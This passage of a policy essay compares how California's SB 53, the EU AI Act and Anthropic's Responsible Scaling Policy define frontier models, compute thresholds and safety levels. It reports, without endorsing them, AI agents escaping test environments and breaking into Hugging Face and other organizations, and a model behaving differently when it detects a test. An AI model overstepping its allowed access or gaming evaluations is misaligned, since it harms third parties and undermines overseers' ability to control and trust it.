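- Larger model: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Only the larger model is a frontier model in California. With this much text, the threshold is about 417 billion parameters. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

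The formula leaves out how well the developer uses those operations. Better data, network designs and training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that these improvements reduce the computing needed by about a factor of six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If a developer trained the smaller model a year after the larger one, its 4.8 × 10^25 operations would be worth about 2.9 × 10^26 at the earlier year's efficiency. The smaller model would then probably be more capable than the larger one, but the law would not cover it.

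These figures are only illustrative, because an average rate of progress does not apply equally to every ability. But they show that the two meanings from 2023 require different adjustments to the threshold. Legislators would have to lower it as methods improve to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, but they might have to raise it as developers spend more each year if they wanted to cover only the few most capable models.

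In 2025 commentators mostly expected that the threshold would have to rise. The law firm Orrick warned of "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), because cheaper computing and continued investment could push more and more developers over a fixed threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, by contrast, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but noted the risk that the law would miss some powerful models.

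### Leading models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had nevertheless advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Claude models used.

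These models were therefore frontier models in the general sense but not under California's definition. The discussion in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on LessWrong, includes a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training. California counts those stages too, so if Kaplan had reported only initial training, some of the models might still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

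Kaplan said "most", so there may be exceptions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer even though many of its models are not frontier models.

The disclosure does not show that Anthropic avoided any duty or kept any safety results secret. The company had been publishing long reports on its models before the law existed. But those reports are voluntary for a model below the threshold, and a less careful company could release an equally capable model without publishing any. A regulator who relied on the mistaken public estimates would also have thought the law covered models that it did not.

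### Duties for models and duties for developers

How much this gap matters depends on whether a law's duties apply to each model above the threshold or to any company that has trained one. SB 53 changed from one approach to the other before it passed.

In the July 2025 draft, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer would have had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it deployed, even a small one. It could have left models out of its safety protocol, but would have had to explain how it decided that they posed no material catastrophic risk. By September, legislators had excluded foundation models below the threshold, one of several changes they made in response to the bill's opponents. The reports, the framework and the duty to report incidents now all apply to frontier models.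 The act encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

The two models from the earlier calculation show the effect most clearly. Suppose company A trained the larger model and, a year later, the smaller, more capable one. Company B has trained only a model like the smaller one. Both have revenue of several billion dollars, all from AI.

| Rule | Must A report on its smaller model? | Must B report on its model? |
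|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes, because A once crossed the line | No |
| SB 53 as enacted | No | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes, if it is more capable than A's earlier models or has weaker safeguards | Yes, if it is B's most capable model |

Attaching duties to developers would have kept a company like Anthropic covered by the law as its methods improved, provided it had trained one large enough model. It could also require paperwork for models that plainly need none, such as a program that completes words on a phone. It would not cover company B, which might use newer methods from the start to reach the same abilities. To cover such companies, legislators have to change the threshold or add a different test.

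### California's annual review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of frontier developer need changing. The department only advises, so the legislature would have to pass any change. The July draft would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. That would have been faster, but it would have given one official more power over who has to comply.

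California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider. If possible, a company should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to it. The test should also be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the result. Training compute meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, since outsiders' estimates of Claude's compute were far from the true figure. All three criteria concern how easily people can apply a definition, but a separate instruction to reflect technological developments lets the department consider whether the threshold still covers the right models.

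On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments only until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. In August, the State of California's list of required reports still showed no report from the department. After the disclosure, the department could still take the new figures into account, but it had less than a month left to do so.

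Officials may also make the definition less important. In November 2026 Newsom's office recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a bill keeps the word "all", the baseline would apply both above and below the 10^26 threshold. But legislators would probably still need a narrower category for the most expensive duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, identifies the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

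### A lower line and a test of size

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a different scope for future laws, mainly with the US Congress in mind. Its rules would cover a developer that

- develops models requiring more than 10^25 operations, and
- either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The lower figure matches the one in the EU's AI Act. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress, so it would not be a lasting solution by itself. The financial tests should last longer, because the leading companies are unlikely to stop spending billions on research even if they need fewer operations each year to reach a given ability. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no products, which SB 53 treats more lightly because it has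 little revenue.

Some of the duties would depend on what a model can do. A developer would have to publish a detailed report on a new covered model if it was materially more capable in a dangerous area than the developer's earlier models, or if it was comparably capable but had weaker safeguards. Twice a year, the developer would also have to assess the risks from all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.

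Anthropic would be subject to these rules, but so would its main competitors, and it already does much of what it proposes. The proposal's financial tests would exempt a small company even if its model was dangerous. Anthropic accepts this risk for now. Under the proposal, an agency would review the criteria every year, and Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

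### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold would return to the question Anderljung and colleagues asked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers can specify dangerous abilities in advance and test for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate key steps in making a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps, which is a much closer measure of the danger than a count of operations.

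Testing for dangerous abilities would be awkward as the only way to decide who the law covers. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company would begin training without knowing whether it would have legal duties. Studies with human novices are slow and expensive, and either every developer would have to run them or the law would need another definition to decide who must. A developer that wanted to avoid being covered would also have a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities. And a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

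Under SB 53, compute and revenue first determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework must then describe the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The weakness Kaplan's figures exposed is in the first step, because the second does not apply to a model below the compute threshold.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure between compute and capability in November 2026. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, which is lower for better models, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four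 equally likely options.

In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Companies could agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal was meant to slow development, not to define "frontier" in law, but a legislator could use perplexity for either purpose.

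Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects better training methods. If a developer finds a way for a model to learn more from the same number of operations, its loss falls. OpenAI's own data show why this matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, examines the results for 13 of the company's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

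Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his examples, which are scored on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
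|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated the three Claude models alike and stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies might respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align. SB 53 avoids this problem because it counts the computing used in every stage of training.

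Losses are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own code, which other companies do not have, and Anthropic used different data. A common test set would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on it would get an artificially low loss. Pachocki had acknowledged this difficulty and that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. For example, somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly. They still thought a limit on perplexity would be better than none, though not as good as other ways of slowing development.

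Kaplan preferred to combine measures of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do themselves. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This approach would be far more informative than a single number, but it would fail California's test of simplicity, and a company could not use it to determine before training whether a law applied to it.

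### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and rely on other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. Developers can calculate training compute cheaply before training begins. A high threshold also excludes nearly all universities, hobbyists and small firms, which cannot afford such large training runs. Sara Hooker objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail.

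Kaplan's disclosure supports Hooker's criticism of fixed numbers, but it does less to weaken the case for using compute as a filter. He still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and no developer has shown that it can build a leading model with a trivial amount. A filter that wrongly includes a harmless model creates some extra work for the developer, but if it wrongly excludes a dangerous one, nobody outside the company may examine that model before release. The threshold should therefore be well below the compute used to train the models that cause concern, and 10^26 operations no longer is.

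Under the current SB 53, a lower compute threshold would add little work for most of the developers it newly covered. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report on each new frontier model, giving the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. If California adds mandatory independent testing, covering a harmless model will become much more expensive. Legislators would then have a stronger reason to use a low compute threshold only to determine who must answer a few questions, and to use the answers to determine who must undergo the tests.

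## "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk": the EU's definition

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. A model must exceed 10^26 operations to be a frontier model in California, whereas exceeding 10^25 in the EU only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the stricter category. The model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) can contest the presumption, and regulators can place a model in that category even if it used fewer operations.

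### Three names in three drafts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. For example, it classed a program for ranking job applicants as high-risk because of that use. A language model that can rank applicants, translate contracts and write poems has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit the scheme.

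EU legislation needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each proposed its own name for the missing category, and negotiators settled on a third term.

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | General purpose AI system | Foundation model | General-purpose AI model |
| Main test | The provider intends it for "generally applicable functions", such as translation or speech recognition | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | Significant generality, competent at many distinct tasks |
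| Includes a large language model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a program that only transcribes speech? | Yes | Probably not | No, in the Commission's view |
| Duties | Those for high-risk systems, in a form the Commission would specify later, unless the provider ruled out high-risk uses | One set for all foundation models, with additions for generative ones | Basic duties for all, more for models with systemic risk |

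The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* links the new category to the rapid spread of generative AI, but this is only part of the explanation. Governments had been discussing general-purpose systems since 2021, and the Council adopted its position just six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT better explains why the Parliament then wrote duties specifically for the models underneath such products.

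The change from "system" to "model" affected who would have duties. A model is a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, meaning a product that people can use. Under the final Act, a company that only supplies a model to other businesses still has its own duties.

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise kept binding rules but reserved the most demanding ones for a few models. It also dropped the term "foundation model", but California's definition of the term, which includes "generality of output" and "wide range of distinctive tasks", follows the Parliament's almost phrase for phrase.

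### Two tiers of models

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The definition gives the properties a model must have, but "significant", "competently" and "wide" are all matters of degree.

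Providers of these models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

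"Systemic risk" here means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop qualifying when better ones appear, as under the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 definition.

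Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the EU applied it to AI. In the 2010 regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board, it means a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. The danger comes largely from connections between institutions, since when one bank fails, its lenders lose money and may fail too. The EU had already extended the term beyond finance in 2022, when the Digital Services Act required very large online platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

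In the AI Act, systemic risk comes from what the most advanced models can do. A model that helps a few people make a pathogen could present systemic risk even if no institution fails. If most European banks used the same simple credit-scoring model, and a flaw in it led them all to make the same bad loans, a financial regulator would call this a systemic risk. It would fall outside the Act's definition, however, because it would not be specific to the most advanced AI models. The EU can keep both meanings as long as each stays in its own regulation, but a bank that develops AI will have to deal with both.

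### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model falls into the stricter systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities according to appropriate tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

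A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, considering factors such as the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It can act on an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts as well.

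The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the EU legislature has given it. The rule takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend a new threshold to the state legislature.

Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to update the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the purpose is to cover only the few most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies developed such models.

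In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed 10^25 operations in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still has 10^25, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December.

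Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have left most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 outside the presumption, going by Kaplan's disclosure. The Commission would then have needed to designate those models one at a time or show through testing that they had high-impact capabilities.

### The July 2025 guidelines

The Act has no number for deciding whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. As an "indicative criterion", a model counts as general-purpose if

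- its training used more than 10^23 operations, and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The figure comes from the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission considered 10^23 operations typical for a model of that size, which corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens of text by the usual formula for training compute. The condition on outputs reflects the Commission's view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other kind of output.

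An earlier draft proposed 10^22 operations. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 because its example models below that level came from academics and non-profit groups, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the final version also added the condition on outputs. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above even the higher figure and another 126 that might be.

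The criterion is only a first indication, and the definition in the Act takes priority over it. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a model that only turns lyrics into songs. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if its training used fewer than 10^23 operations. In 2022, the Council had used speech recognition as an example of a generally applicable function. Between the draft and the guidelines, the EU's idea of "general" therefore changed from what many customers might want to how many different things one model can do.

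The guidelines also address companies that modify somebody else's model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that such a company may become a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. A small firm that downloads a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 of its own does not become the provider, because one third of the original is about 3.2 × 10^25. California also spares this firm, but by a different test.

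The one-third rule keeps most businesses that adapt a model free of a provider's duties. However, it is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A developer can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to stop a downloaded model from refusing dangerous requests. Under the rule, this change would count as less significant than extensive extra training on recipes.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

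### Four models in two jurisdictions

Suppose four companies each release a text model in Europe and California in late 2026. All four models were trained on a broad range of text, and each company had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Model | Training operations | Likely status in the EU | What could change the EU status | Status in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant | 8 × 10^22 | Not a general-purpose model | Evidence that it is competent at a wide range of tasks | Not a frontier model |
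| Office assistant | 5 × 10^24 | General-purpose model | Evidence of high-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | Not a frontier model |
| Programming assistant | 3 × 10^25 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | A successful argument that it does not present systemic risks | Not a frontier model |
| Research assistant | 2 × 10^26 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | The same | Frontier model, from a large frontier developer |

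The laws differ most in how they treat the programming assistant. In the EU, its provider must assess the risks and report serious incidents, while in California none of SB 53's duties for frontier models apply to it. The same is true of any leading model of 2026 trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

The EU's lower threshold has the same weakness as California's. If efficiency improved sixfold a year and the office assistant's developer trained it a year later, it would be about as capable as the programming assistant. The EU at least has a remedy, since the Commission can designate the office assistant, but the Commission would first need to notice that it stood out among the models below the threshold, and the provider would have little reason to point it out.

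The results of California's law are easier to predict because a company can usually tell which duties it has from its training compute, revenue and training data. In the EU, a company may have to wait for the Commission's answer, but a mistaken number is less likely to determine the outcome.

### Agents that left their test environments

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not investigate or fine providers until a year later (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

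Two incidents that summer tested the definition almost immediately. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

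According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

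The incidents happened during testing, and the Act excludes much of that activity. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the whole Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the market, so a company that has not yet done so may have no duties for that model.

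Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides of the dispute from the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

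The comparison explains why someone might want the Act to apply, but neither exclusion has an exception for escapes. Article 2(8) does have an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which means planned, temporary tests outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not plan to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

The Commission has a better argument if the company was already selling the escaped model or later released it. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines begins with the main pretraining run. Stanciuc reports a similar argument from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Providers also have to notify the Commission once they know that a model will meet the condition, which suggests that some duties can begin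 before release.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company never intends to release. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organization Apollo Research, identifies four readings that could bring internal use within the Act's scope. On one reading, a company puts an AI system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the EU, and the rules then also apply to the model inside it.

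The Act's preamble gives this reading some support. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build the next commercial model might well be essential. But a model that researchers are only testing is not yet in service, even internally. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a summary of the memorandum, accepts that Article 2(8) excludes activities before any deployment. The outcome could therefore depend on whether OpenAI's researchers were already using the model for their work or only evaluating it.

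The same uncertainty affects incident reports. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly and also told the AI Office about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. American state laws leave less room for this dispute. SB 53 expressly mentions internal deployment, and Huxiu notes that the Illinois law also names development, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

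No court has ruled on the exclusions. If the Court of Justice adopts Scannell's reading, a company could test a model trained with far more than 10^25 operations for months without having any duties under the Act for that model. If the Court accepts the Commission's reading, the Act would apply to a company only once its containment failed, so the company could not know in advance which tests the law covered.

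## "AI Safety Level": a company's own vocabulary and its revisions

Companies also write definitions for their own rules, and they can change these without persuading a court or a legislature. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes in each. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

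The policy's best-known term is "AI Safety Level", or ASL. Anthropic adapted it from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, where a higher number means stricter precautions.

### One name for models and safeguards

The first version of the policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. "ASL-3" referred both to models with the dangerous abilities and to the safeguards they needed, so "an ASL-3 model" could mean a model that had those abilities or one that had those safeguards.

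Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave the two concepts separate names. "Capability threshold" now meant a level of ability that required stronger safeguards, and "ASL" meant only a group of safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the 2023 usage, this would have been hard to announce without implying that the model was dangerous.

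Version 2.0 also weakened one trigger. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would have needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which only prompted more testing and faster preparation. The company explained that it had chosen the original level before it understood the threat well, and no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3.

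At the same time, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. In two cases, the new policy relaxed the requirement Anthropic had missed, though both changes are defensible. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy dropped that safety margin because nobody knew how to measure it reliably.

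### The weeks before ASL-3

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it had ASL-3 models. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

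Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and narrowed the range of people whom the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. For example, it no longer covered an engineer who carefully planned to copy a model using their own access. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May.

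Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before announcing that it was in effect, so outsiders could not tell whether the company would have met the earlier version.

### Why version 3.0 stopped defining future levels

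On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that preset levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the studies finish.

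The thresholds for automating AI research caused similar problems. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but acknowledged that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that models had reached the top of most autonomy tests, so Anthropic's conclusion in its February risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

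Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels by itself. It had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but expected them to require protection against the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research organization, had reported that the highest standard of such protection was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

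Version 3.0 instead describes what a developer should be able to argue. For instance, once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The early safety levels resembled extensional definitions because they listed controls. The new wording states the result the controls must achieve, so it can cover safeguards nobody has invented yet. But somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may judge this differently, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide.

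In Version 3.4, Anthropic still uses the term "AI Safety Level" for the safeguards on existing models and promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". It no longer uses numbered levels to specify safeguards for future models.

The capability thresholds also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for novel weapons at systems that could "significantly help" make weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Whether the new threshold covers more models depends on whether models first become able to help significantly with the more damaging weapons or to replace experts in making the less damaging ones.

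### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic has had the most difficulty defining its threshold for automated research, which is meant to mark the point at which AI begins to improve AI so quickly that other dangers could appear faster than people can prepare for them. The threshold is met if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress and thinks automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

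Version 3.0 described the doubling as compressing two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI progress was twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Version 3.1, in April, specified the first meaning and gave an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing and also make their methods 3 times as efficient. The combined effect is

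3 × 3 = 9

so "effective" growth is 9-fold. Two such years in a row would give

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in one year, rather than 18-fold, because each year's gains multiply those of the year before.

The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improved, their efficiency would grow 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Computing would still grow 3-fold, so the total would be 27-fold. That is one and a half times the normal rate, because 27 = 9^1.5. To reach 81-fold growth with the same 3-fold growth in computing, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, as much as it normally does in three years. Doubling researchers' output may not even double the pace at which methods improve, since some of their ideas will overlap and their experiments still need computing time.

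Version 3.1 compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, in July, added a comparison with the fastest progress Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The following cases apply both versions to the same invented growth rates, with 9-fold as the fastest earlier rate.

| Growth this year | Expected growth without AI's help | Doubled under version 3.1? | Doubled under version 3.4? |
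|---|---|---|---|
| 81-fold | 9-fold | Yes | Yes |
| 27-fold | 9-fold | No | No |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | Yes | No |

In the last case, progress would have slowed without AI, perhaps because of a shortage of chips, and AI only kept it at its old pace. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It also replaced the requirement that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration with a requirement that it "seems likely" to do so. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet.

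### Meeting the threshold without naming a model

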